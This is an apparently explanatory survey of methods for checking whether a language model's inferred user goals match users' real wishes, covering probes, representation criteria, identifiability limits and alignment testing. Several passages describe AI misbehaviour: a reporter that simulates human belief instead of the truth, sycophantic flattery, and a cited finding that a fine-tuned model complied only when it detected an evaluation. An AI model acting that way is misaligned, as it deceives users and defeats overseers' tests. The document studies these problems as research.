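# Verifying That a Model's Inferred User Goals Match What the User Wanted

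## How a model infers and uses a user's goal

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has to estimate what a person wants from its answer. People rarely say how much detail they need, what they already know or what they will do with the reply, so the model infers these things from the wording, earlier messages and patterns it learned in training. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to recover such estimates from a model's internal state. Verification goes further by comparing the model's estimate with what the person did want. This is difficult because the estimate is encoded in long lists of numbers and researchers can't directly observe what the person wanted.

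Suppose someone types, "Here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The writer may want praise or criticism, and the message doesn't make clear which. A model that infers she wants praise will congratulate her, while one that infers she wants criticism will ask about drainage holes and the width of the entrance. Either reply can be fluent and kind without being what she wanted. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used this message in an experiment, preceded by a sentence that established whether the writer wanted praise or criticism.

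### From the words to a guess

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many processing stages called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms the vector at each position. The model uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

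The numbers that the network computes at each layer are its activations, and the technical literature calls the space they lie in the "latent space". In the birdhouse example, the writer may have begun by mentioning how proud she was. The first word of the reply can depend on that remark only if attention carries some trace of it forward, past "It works now", to the position where the reply begins. That position is therefore a natural place to look for the model's guess about her goal.

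An activation vector with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Activations for messages from people who want criticism may tend to lie further along some line through that space than activations for messages from people who want praise. Researchers call this a direction for the wish for criticism. To find such a direction, they often train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict a property such as the user's goal from the activations alone, without the text. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to the activations while the model generates its reply and observe how the reply changes. If the model uses the direction for criticism, it should write more about the birdhouse's flaws when researchers add a vector along that direction.

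### Implicit and explicit conditioning

A response is conditioned on an inferred goal if a different inferred goal would have led to a different response. In an ordinary chatbot this conditioning is implicit, because nobody designed a component to hold the user's goal. If the activations encode a guess about the goal, that guess is a by-product of training, and researchers have to search for it.

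Other systems make the conditioning explicit. A separate network, the encoder, computes a vector from a user's history, and the designers feed that vector to the model as an extra input. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to a reward model, a network that scores candidate responses. The reward model takes the request *x*, a response *y* and the user's vector *z*, and it returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*, *z*). Training pushes the score of the response that the user preferred above the score of the one that the user rejected. The difference between two scores gives the probability that this user prefers the one response to the other:

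p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, z) = σ( r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If congratulations on the birdhouse score one point higher than a critique, given the writer's *z*, the predicted probability that she prefers congratulations is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the same message came from a user whose vector reflects a liking for blunt comments, the difference might be −1 and the probability about 0.27.

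Researchers do not have to search for an explicit vector, and they can swap it for another user's to see what changes. They still do not know what its numbers mean, because training favours any vector that helps to rank responses. *z* could encode a preference for short replies as easily as a wish for praise. The effect of *z* also varies, because in this design the network gives it less weight when the evidence about the user's preferences is uncertain.

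### Four things and three questions

Four things need separate names, partly because they can all happen to agree. The *intended expectation* is what the person wanted from the response. The *inferred goal* is the model's estimate of what the person wants, whether it is represented in activations or in an explicit vector. The *reading* is an interpretability tool's output about the inferred goal, such as "criticism, 0.9" from a probe. The *response* is the text the person receives.

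Anyone can inspect the model's reading of the request and its response, but the user's intended expectation is even less accessible than the model's inferred goal. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a proposal for adapting a model to an individual user, defines a quantity *R* for the user's satisfaction with a given response to a given request. It treats *R* as the user's own judgment, which neither the model nor an outside algorithm can observe directly. What the user does next is indirect evidence. If the birdhouse's maker receives a list of flaws and writes back that she only wanted to show the birdhouse to someone, she is probably trying to get a reply she will like better. *UPSHIFT* assumes that follow-up messages have this aim on average, not in every case, because some may simply move the task along and people's goals change in mid-conversation.

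Verification then comes down to three questions:

- Is the reading true to the model? (reading against inferred goal)
- Does the model act on the inferred goal? (inferred goal against response)
- Is the inferred goal what the person wanted? (inferred goal against intended expectation)

All three comparisons involve the inferred goal, which nobody can simply look up. Any one of the three questions can have a bad answer while the other two have good ones. In the table, the writer always wants praise.

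| What goes wrong | Inferred goal | Reading | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | praise | praise | praise |
| The reading | praise | criticism | praise |
| The model's use of the inferred goal | praise | praise | criticism |
| The inference | criticism | criticism | criticism |

When the model guesses the writer's goal correctly and only the probe's reading of that guess is wrong, she still gets the response she wanted. The probe's makers may have trained it on messages in which people who wanted criticism also tended to mention publication, so her mention of her craft blog could have triggered the wrong reading. The error does harm later if an operator trusts the probe and changes the model's correct guess.

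A model can also infer a user's goal correctly and not act on it. Kwon found this in a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. A probe could decode from the model's activations that writers wanted recognition, but the model withheld unrequested feedback from them only about 65% of the time. This may happen because training has made feedback the standard reply to anything that people share.

A model can infer the wrong goal even when the probe reports that inference correctly and the reply follows from it. For example, a model may wrongly infer that a writer wants criticism. The probe then reports that inference, and the reply lists the flaws. Improving the probe would not uncover the mistake, so somebody has to find out what the writer wanted.

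An error in inferring the goal can also be cancelled by an error in acting on it. If a model wrongly infers that this writer wants criticism, but it tends to praise everything, she still gets the praise she hoped for. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred the right goal. When a user is dissatisfied, the model may have inferred the wrong goal, or it may have inferred the right one and not acted on it.

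### When an internal state counts as a representation

All of this assumes that some state inside the network represents the user's goal. In machine learning this assumption is nearly trivial, because practitioners call any intermediate state of a network a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science require more. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding wrote about grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, but the criteria also apply to a user's goal, and each comes with a test.

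The test for information is a probe. Let *Z* be the writer's wish and *h* the activation. The information that one carries about the other is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the wish beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. If half of all writers want praise and half want criticism, *H*(*Z*) is one bit. A probe's expected error, in the form of its cross-entropy loss, cannot fall below *H*(*Z* | *h*). A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits would thus show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the wish. A probe that fails shows much less, since a better one might succeed.

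An activation can carry information that the model doesn't use, so use has to be a separate condition. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets. Harding's test for use is an intervention. Researchers alter the activation so that it carries less information about the wish, leave its information about everything else roughly as it was, and check whether the output gets worse. Leaving the other information intact is hard because the same numbers carry information about many properties at once. If the intervention also removes information about what object the writer built, a worse reply is little evidence that the model used her wish. Harding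 accepts that experiments can only approximate the ideal, and treats representation as a matter of degree.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers push the activation towards the true value. If the output improves, the activation had misrepresented the property. Harding distinguishes misrepresentation from having no representation at all. If a model's activations carry no information about what writers want, researchers have no wrong representation to correct in the birdhouse case.

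Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal state of a language model counts as a belief. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They consider it redundant to also require that the state be able to misrepresent, since a state that marks statements as true can mark a false one as true. Two of the criteria are also useful for inferred goals. Coherence would require that the inferred goal stay the same when the user rewords her message without changing its meaning. Uniformity would require that a method for decoding the goal work for requests about short stories and spreadsheets as well as birdhouses. A probe that meets only one criterion can mislead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined truth probes that scored above 80% on a set of common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".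 The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

Yetman keeps versions of Harding's information and use criteria but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a map that is wrong about everything except the highways serves a driver who never leaves them. A representation can still be inaccurate, which is the point that matters for verification, but the argument exposes a problem with Harding's test, which detects misrepresentation by checking whether correcting the representation improves the output. Suppose a model wrongly infers that the birdhouse's maker wants criticism,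 but praises her anyway. Correcting the inferred goal would not improve the output, so the test would find no misrepresentation. The test also requires knowing the true value and what counts as a better output. A linguist can supply both for parts of speech, but for the birdhouse they have to come from the writer.

### Why a faithful tool reports mistakes

Because a model can misjudge what a user wants, a tool for reading the model's inferred goal should be judged by how well it matches the model's inference. It should report "criticism" whenever the model has inferred that a writer wants criticism, even if the writer wanted praise. If a model infers the wish correctly for 90 writers out of 100, a perfect tool would match the model's inference every time and the writers' wishes 90 times. A probe that matched the writers' wishes 97 times would seem more accurate but would be a worse tool,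 because it would misreport what the model inferred in at least seven cases.

Activations preserve most of what was in the input text, so a powerful probe can compute the writer's wish from them independently of the model's own estimate. Harding takes this danger from the technical literature on probing. The usual training encourages it, because the labels are the true values of the property, and the model's own estimates aren't available to use instead. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest beginning with cases where the model is almost certainly right, much as an interpreter of an unknown language begins with chairs and rain before moving on to monetary policy. Once a method works there, researchers can extend it to cases where the model may be mistaken. For goals, that would mean starting with writers who ask outright for bluntness. The extension depends on the model encoding obvious and doubtful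 cases in the same way. The evidence on truth is discouraging, because the direction that encodes it appears to shift even between closely related kinds of statement.

A description of a model's inference about a user can be accurate even when the inference is mistaken. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found that early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports on this behavior using a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In the Russian case, the descriptions indicated that the model strongly represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The cues in the message did not support that inference, so the descriptions were not evidence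 of the user's first language, though they were probably right about the model. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the message reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then found the likely cause, which was training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

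If the researchers had graded the tool by how accurately it described users, they would have penalized the output that led them to the fault. But they could not assume its descriptions were right, because the tool also invents details, such as lines that are not in the model's input. When a description of the user is false, the error may be the model's or the tool's, and in this case the researchers needed the altered message and the training data to tell which.

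## What a user's words and choices can settle

A model infers what a user wants from its input alone. A researcher checking the inference has little more evidence, namely what the user said and what she chose or did afterwards. This evidence limits how often even a perfect model could be right and how much anyone could prove about its inferences.

### The ceiling set by the message

Suppose equal numbers of users want praise and criticism, and they all write either "It works now" or "It works now, I think". Of those who want praise, 70% write the first version, and of those who want criticism, 70% write the second. When a model receives the second version, its best guess is that the user wants criticism, and it will be right 70% of the time. Further training cannot raise that figure, because the users it misjudges typed the same words as those it judges correctly.

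The limit can also be put in bits. The writer's wish *Z* starts with an uncertainty of one bit. Once the model has the message *M*, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | M) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88

so the message supplies about 0.12 of the one bit needed. The network computes its activations *h* from the message, and computation cannot add information about the writer:

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; M) ≈ 0.12

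Processing data cannot add information about its source, a result information theorists call the data-processing inequality. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a counterpart for goals that people reveal through behaviour. If two goals would produce the same data, no computation on that data can distinguish them.

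*M* stands for everything the model receives, including earlier messages and any stored history. Training adds general knowledge about people, such as how often hesitant writers want criticism, but not whether this particular writer does.

More text helps, though sometimes less than one would expect. If the writer gives a second hint of the same strength, independent of the first given her wish, the two hints together supply 0.22 bits, but the best guesser is still right only 70% of the time. The hints agree in 58% of conversations, and the guess is then right 84% of the time. In the other 42% they cancel out, and the guess is right half the time. A third hint raises the overall accuracy to 78%.

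A probe that scored 85% on the single messages would therefore be suspect, because it must have had access to something besides the message. With real text, researchers don't know the highest achievable score in advance and have to estimate it.

### One conversation and many

A model is well calibrated if the goals to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. If a well-calibrated model reads "It works now, I think" and assigns a 70% probability to the writer wanting criticism, its best guess will be wrong for three in ten such writers, even though it has used the evidence perfectly. If one of them complains that she wanted praise, that shows the model was wrong about her, but it is weak evidence that the model is bad at estimating.

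Researchers need many conversations to judge the estimator. If a calibrated model assigned 70% to its guesses in 100 conversations, the number of correct guesses would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6. An overconfident model that assigned 90% to the same guesses would be easy to detect, because about 70 would be correct instead of the expected 90. Distinguishing 70% from 75% takes around 400 conversations.

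Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that assigns 50% to each wish for every writer is calibrated too. Calibration also depends on who the users are. If nine writers in ten want praise, a writer who adds "I think" still has a 79% chance of wanting it, so the best guess is praise whatever she writes. Always guessing praise is right 90% of the time but wrong for everyone who wants criticism. Researchers can see this only if they count errors separately for each goal.

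A single conversation can still show that a model made an inference the evidence doesn't support, as with the English message that Claude answered in Russian. That inference would have been bad even if the user did come from Moscow, and researchers can establish this without asking the user.

### The same choices, different goals

The calculations so far assumed that somebody could sort the writers by what they wanted. In practice, researchers often infer this from behaviour, such as which of two replies a person picks or whether she rephrases her request. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone never establishes what a person wants.

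Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns. A reward function *R* gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns the reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner therefore includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the best case for the observer, in which he knows π completely and would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

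The argument begins with the observation that any reward function fits. Whatever *R* someone proposes, there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs π, and that planner makes the proposal compatible. Such a planner is absurd as psychology, but nothing in the behaviour excludes it. If the birdhouse's maker always picks a critique over congratulations, at least three accounts of her fit:

| What she values | How she chooses | What she picks |
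|---|---|---|
| The critique | Takes what she values most | Critique |
| Anything except the critique | Takes what she values least | Critique |
| Nothing | Takes the critique regardless of her values | Critique |

The first account looks sensible for one choice. Extended to everything she does, it implies that she wanted each of her typos.

We can't choose among the three accounts in the table by simplicity, because all three are about as simple as an explanation of her can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. For any compatible pair, applying *p* to *R* yields π and takes very little code, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each account in the table also takes very little code once π is given, so none is much more complex than π.

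A reasonable account must also specify how strong each of her biases is, for example how far an irrelevant number sways the price she would pay for wine, and how much further it sways the price for chocolate. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, so these details do not follow from π. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this step informally and state it as a conjecture. If it holds, a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd accounts over the reasonable one.

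Even if the absurd accounts could be excluded, simplicity could not show whether a person pursues her goals or defeats them. Reversing the sign of everything in a reasonable pair produces a description of someone who has the opposite goals and systematically works against them. That person would behave identically, and describing her takes hardly any more code. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not solve this problem.

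An assumption about how people choose, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, resolves the ambiguity. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Asking the user still requires one, because the answer "I wanted criticism" is also behaviour, and it counts as evidence only if people mostly know and report what they want. That assumption is modest, and the argument is no reason to doubt that most people who ask for criticism want some. But researchers who claim to have checked a model against users' goals rely on this assumption or a similar one, and should state which.

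Examining how people make a decision can help identify their goal when the choice alone doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at the poker table with a full house that loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that he does. These goals are opposites here, but her decision procedure would distinguish them. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his manner and calls when it is low. This test works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is that. Researchers can inspect a language model's internal states in this way, though not its user's, and they then have to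 determine whether they have interpreted those states correctly.

### What stays open when people choose well

Even if researchers know exactly how a person turns her goals into choices, they can't tell some goals apart. Skalse and colleagues work out which ones for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data.

How much researchers can learn from comparisons between two options depends on how consistently people choose. If the birdhouse's maker always prefers a gentle critique to plain praise and plain praise to a harsh critique, researchers learn the order of her preferences but not the distances between them. If she instead picks the gentle critique over the praise 73% of the time and the praise over the harsh critique 95% of the time, the logistic formula for preferences gives gaps of one point and three points. Occasional inconsistency is therefore more informative than perfect consistency.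 The distances matter when a model must choose without knowing how she will react, for instance between a bland reply and a blunt one that might delight or hurt her. These estimates are valid only if her choices follow the formula precisely and researchers repeat each question often enough to measure the percentages.

Comparisons between whole conversations leave something else open. Let *s* be the state of the conversation before a step and *s*′ the state after it, and let γ be a discount factor, a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then the reward function

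R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

ranks whole conversations exactly as *R*₁ does, for any function Φ that has the same value at every starting state. To see why, set Φ to 1 when the model has just asked a clarifying question and to 0 otherwise. Asking the question now earns an extra γ. The next step costs 1, which the discount reduces to γ as well, and the two cancel. Ratings of complete conversations therefore cannot show whether a user liked being asked the question or only liked what came of it.

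When actions have uncertain outcomes, even a full record of a person's actions may not show what she wants. Suppose she posts her birdhouse on a forum where half the replies praise and half criticize. Her posting is consistent with a value of 2 for praise and 0 for criticism, but also with the reverse, since posting is worth 1 on average either way. If nine replies in ten become critical, posting is worth 0.2 under the first set of values and 1.8 under the second, and her past actions can't show which is right. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the odds have changed, a reward function learned under the old odds can imply practically any average value under the new ones. The proof assumes that rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action. A user's history with one version of a chatbot could mislead in the same way once a new version answers the same requests differently.

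Combining two kinds of data narrows down the user's possible goals if each kind resolves ambiguities that the other leaves open. Most kinds share their ambiguities in the same environment, so observing the user in a different environment tends to help more. For example, watching the woman on both forums would settle what she was hoping for.

Many of these ambiguities are harmless. Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as a problem only if the remaining candidate goals call for different actions. If the best reply is the same whether the user liked the clarifying question or only its result, there is no need to determine which she liked. Verification therefore only has to determine the user's goal in enough detail to choose the response. The numbers in an explicit goal vector may remain undetermined even then, since different vectors can yield the same preferences.

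### When the user is mistaken about the effect of her words

People also choose badly because they misunderstand the system they are using. A user may type "be brutal" because she believes it makes a chatbot more thorough. If the reply is harsh, an observer who assumes she knew what the phrase would do will conclude that she likes harsh replies.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer people's goals from how they control a machine. The researchers assume that a person's actions are close to the best ones given what she believes about the machine, even if her beliefs are false. They first give people tasks with known goals and find the beliefs that best explain their actions. They then use these beliefs to interpret the same people's actions when the goal is unknown.

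Each added assumption rules out a particular way that wrong beliefs could explain a person's actions. The researchers found that learning the right beliefs was usually too difficult without knowing the person's goals. With only one known task, her actions fit the belief that anything she does will lead straight to the target, so they use several tasks with different targets. They can also keep the inferred beliefs close to the truth by assuming that she mistook each action she took for another real action. They also assume that her beliefs don't change while they observe her.

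In a simulated navigation task, a standard method failed to learn the user's reward function when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that Reddy and colleagues had recovered. A rival method that estimated beliefs and goals together, without the known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than theirs, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

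They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then translated each input into the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is indirect evidence that the recovered beliefs were right, because nobody could check them against the players' actual beliefs.

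Researchers could do the same for a chatbot by giving people stated goals, such as "get this reviewed harshly", and recording how they phrase their requests. They could then use those phrasings to interpret the same people's messages when their goals are unknown. The method may not work for chatbots, though. For tasks with continuous motion, Reddy and colleagues described a person's beliefs with at most seven numbers, and beliefs about how a chatbot reacts to wording would surely take many more.

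### Wanting and approving

A model that seems to estimate what its user wants may instead be estimating what she will approve of. People tend to approve of answers that give them what they wanted, so the two usually coincide, and any data in which they always coincide fits both hypotheses equally well. The difference matters when a user cannot judge the answer. For example, someone who asks whether her birdhouse is ready for spring may be delighted to hear that it is, even if the answer is wrong and no birds nest there.

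*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses a problem with the same structure. In its example, a vault guards a diamond, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To forecast such a video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. Humans supply the training answers for situations simple enough that they can be sure.

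Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into an answer in human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple situations a person would believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally well. If the humans mislabel an example, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistake. Otherwise, the answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, which is when the developers most need a true answer. Christiano and colleagues reject any training scheme for which they can describe a plausible failure, and they do not claim that training would produce the human simulator.

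Estimating what the user wants corresponds to the direct translator, and estimating what she will approve of corresponds to the human simulator. If a company trains a model on users' ratings, a user who rates a pleasing but useless answer highly is like the mistaken labeller. The parallel is imperfect because a user has a good deal of authority over what she wants, while a spectator has no special authority over where a diamond is. A user's approval is misleading mainly when she lacks information or approves before seeing the consequences.

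A test needs cases in which the user lacks information, and a record of what the user wants that doesn't come from the user's rating. Researchers could recruit people who have built birdhouses and ask them beforehand whether they want the birdhouse for nesting birds or only as an ornament. Every birdhouse would have an entrance too small for any bird, and only some builders would know enough to notice. In their messages to the model, the builders would mention the birdhouse's purpose and show how much they know about entrance sizes.

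| Purpose | Can she spot the fault? | Reply that serves her purpose | Reply she would rate highest on reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting | Yes | "The entrance is too small" | "The entrance is too small" |
| Nesting | No | "The entrance is too small" | "It's ready" |
| Ornament | Yes | "It's ready" | "It's ready" |
| Ornament | No | "It's ready" | "It's ready" |

Other builders would have to rate the replies to confirm the last column, since some people are glad to hear of a fault they had missed. If the model is estimating what the builder wants, its estimate should depend on her purpose and not on whether she can spot the fault. If it is estimating what she would approve of, the estimate should depend on whether she can spot the fault when she wants nesting birds, and should not depend on her purpose when she can't spot it. Researchers could train a probe on the three combinations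 in which the reply she wants is also the one she would approve of, then apply it to builders who want birds and can't see the fault. They should examine the replies separately, because a model may represent what the user wants correctly and still flatter her, a tendency that experiments on sycophancy measure.

The sentence that reveals what a builder knows could confound the results. If it mentions entrance sizes, the model may discuss them for reasons unrelated to her approval. Testing several wordings would help, as would a control sentence about something equally technical, such as varnish.

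A model could also pass by predicting a later approval. The builder will notice in spring that no bird has come, so a model that predicted her spring rating would point out the small entrance today. Christiano and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they try to repair their training scheme. They suggest taking the answers from a person who secretly tampers with the vault, since she knows what an onlooker would miss. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough onlooker, one who checks for every trick a human could devise, then does as well as an honest one. They also suggest giving the humans AI assistants that extend their understanding, but note that a reporter could simulate the assisted humans too. Choosing between the reporters by some other property of their answers also has problems. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, considers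 rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, but a human simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider.

For ordinary requests, the regress is less worrying than it sounds. If a model could predict what its user would approve of after a season of experience and an explanation from an expert, it would serve her about as well as a model that tracked what she wanted. But no such test can cover a fault that the model can detect and the researchers can't, because they wouldn't know to include it.

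### What a short test can certify

None of this rules out a useful guarantee. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask for something more limited than the discovery of an agent's goal. They want a kind of driving test, a few questions that establish whether an agent will act well by a given person's standards. Let *V*\* be the most that any policy could achieve from a state *s*, measured by the person's reward function, and *V*^π′ what the agent's policy π′ achieves. The agent is ε-aligned if

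V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every state s

and exactly aligned if ε is zero. Its own reward function may differ from the person's, provided that it leads to equally good actions.

Their main theorem assumes that the agent always acts optimally for some reward function, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. The agent's values are then a list of weights **w**′. Each comparison between a good option and a worse one gives a condition on the weights,

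**w**′ · (Φ(good) − Φ(worse)) > 0

where Φ lists how much of each feature an option contains. An agent that meets all the conditions is certain to act well. Many conditions follow from others, so the tester can drop them, and the few that remain form the test.

For example, suppose a reply to the birdhouse's maker can contain a compliment, a useful criticism, both or neither, and that she values each but the criticism more. Comparing every pair of replies would take six questions, but two are enough. The test asks whether the model prefers a compliment to nothing and whether it prefers a criticism to a compliment. A model with both preferences has positive weights in the right order, so it must rank all four replies as she does. The guarantee fails if the model's preferences are not a weighted sum, as when it treats a compliment next to a criticism as insincere and scores the pair below the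 criticism alone.

In one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, two such questions are enough to verify any agent that meets the assumptions. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to test ε-alignment across an infinite family of environments with the same states and reward function. This test requires a tester who can design the environments freely and see the agent's complete policy in each.

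Usually a person can't write down her reward function, so the tester has to estimate it from her choices. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. They asked 100 questions of a simulated person whose preferences followed a fixed formula, then reduced the answers to a test of six questions, which classified every agent correctly. In a first pilot with real human preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate. The theorem guarantees only that the agent agrees with the reward function the tester used, so any error in estimating what the person wants carries over into the certificate.

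The theorem applies when the tester can ask about the agent's rewards or preferences. If the tester can only watch what the agent does, no finite number of observations can certify exact alignment, because an agent that sometimes acts badly may happen to act well every time it is observed. For example, an agent with an independent 90% chance of choosing correctly each time would pass a test of 20 observations about 12% of the time.

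A language model may also detect that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model can do this, its good behaviour in a finite number of tests does not uniquely identify how it tends to behave elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to produce a model that complied when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and behaved differently when an equivalent prompt did not.

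## Reading the inferred goal with probes

A model's behaviour doesn't always show what it took its user to want, so researchers also look in its activations. The simplest and most common tool for this is the linear probe. Probes can help test whether a description of the inferred goal matches what the model inferred, but a high probe score is weaker evidence of a match than it seems.

### How a linear probe works

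A researcher collects messages and labels each one with its writer's goal, say 1 for criticism and 0 for praise. She runs the model on each message, picks one layer and one token position, and records the activation vector *h* there. The usual position is the last token before the reply. The probe then computes

p = σ( w · h + b )

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The result *p* is the probability that the probe gives to criticism. If activations had only two numbers, a message with *h* = (2, −1) and a probe with *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5 would give 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* fits the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. It leaves the language model itself unchanged.

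The researcher then tests the probe on messages held out of training. She should compute the accuracy for each goal separately and average the two, so that a probe can't score well by always giving the more common answer. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this balanced accuracy, on which such a probe scores 50%. For a property with several values, such as age group, researchers usually train one probe per value to distinguish that value from the others.

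A high score can be evidence that the model inferred the goal, because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. If that sum is enough to recover the goal, the model must already have worked the goal out from the user's words. This argument fails when the words make the goal obvious, because the model then had nothing difficult to work out.

### Four attributes of the user

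Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported an influential experiment of this kind in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They probed Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, for its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, rather than for what the user wanted.

The researchers couldn't find real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 synthetic ones. Each prompt gave the user an attribute, such as being male, and asked for a conversation that reflected it. To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the conversations. Its guesses matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it often couldn't determine education.

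Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%. For the reading probes, they added "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) after the user's last message and took the activation at the final word. At their best layers, these probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98. For the control probes, intended mainly for steering, they took the activation at the end of the user's own message. These scored between 0.91 and 0.96.

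Chen and colleagues took the results as evidence that the chatbot has an internal model of its user. They also found that accuracy generally rose from layer to layer, which suggested to them that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. That inference is weak for the reading probes. The final word is the same in every conversation, so its activations are identical before the first layer and no probe can beat guessing there. Accuracy has to rise as attention brings in information from earlier in the conversation, whether that is a conclusion about the user or only traces of her words.

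The added sentence also prompts Llama to estimate the user's age, so the probe may be reading an estimate that Llama doesn't make when it's just answering a question about birdhouses. The control probes avoid this problem.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A score of 0.96 is less impressive if the labels were easy to guess. In the single-author preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well one can predict the property from a limited set of simple inputs, which the researcher must specify. The ceiling is how well one could possibly predict it from the full input.

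Let *T* be the property, for instance how blunt a reply the writer wants on a scale from 0 to 10. Let *O* be the simple inputs and *I* the full input. The usual score for predictions on such a scale is *R*², the share of the variation in *T* that the predictions account for. It is 0 for someone who always guesses the average and 1 for someone who is always right. The floor and the ceiling are

ρ²(O) = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

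ρ²(I) = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where Var(*T* | *O*) is the variance that remains for someone who knows *O*, and E averages it over all messages. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom. If a probe on the activations *H* scores *R*²(*H*), its normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

U(H) = ( R²(H) − ρ²(O) ) / ( ρ²(I) − ρ²(O) )

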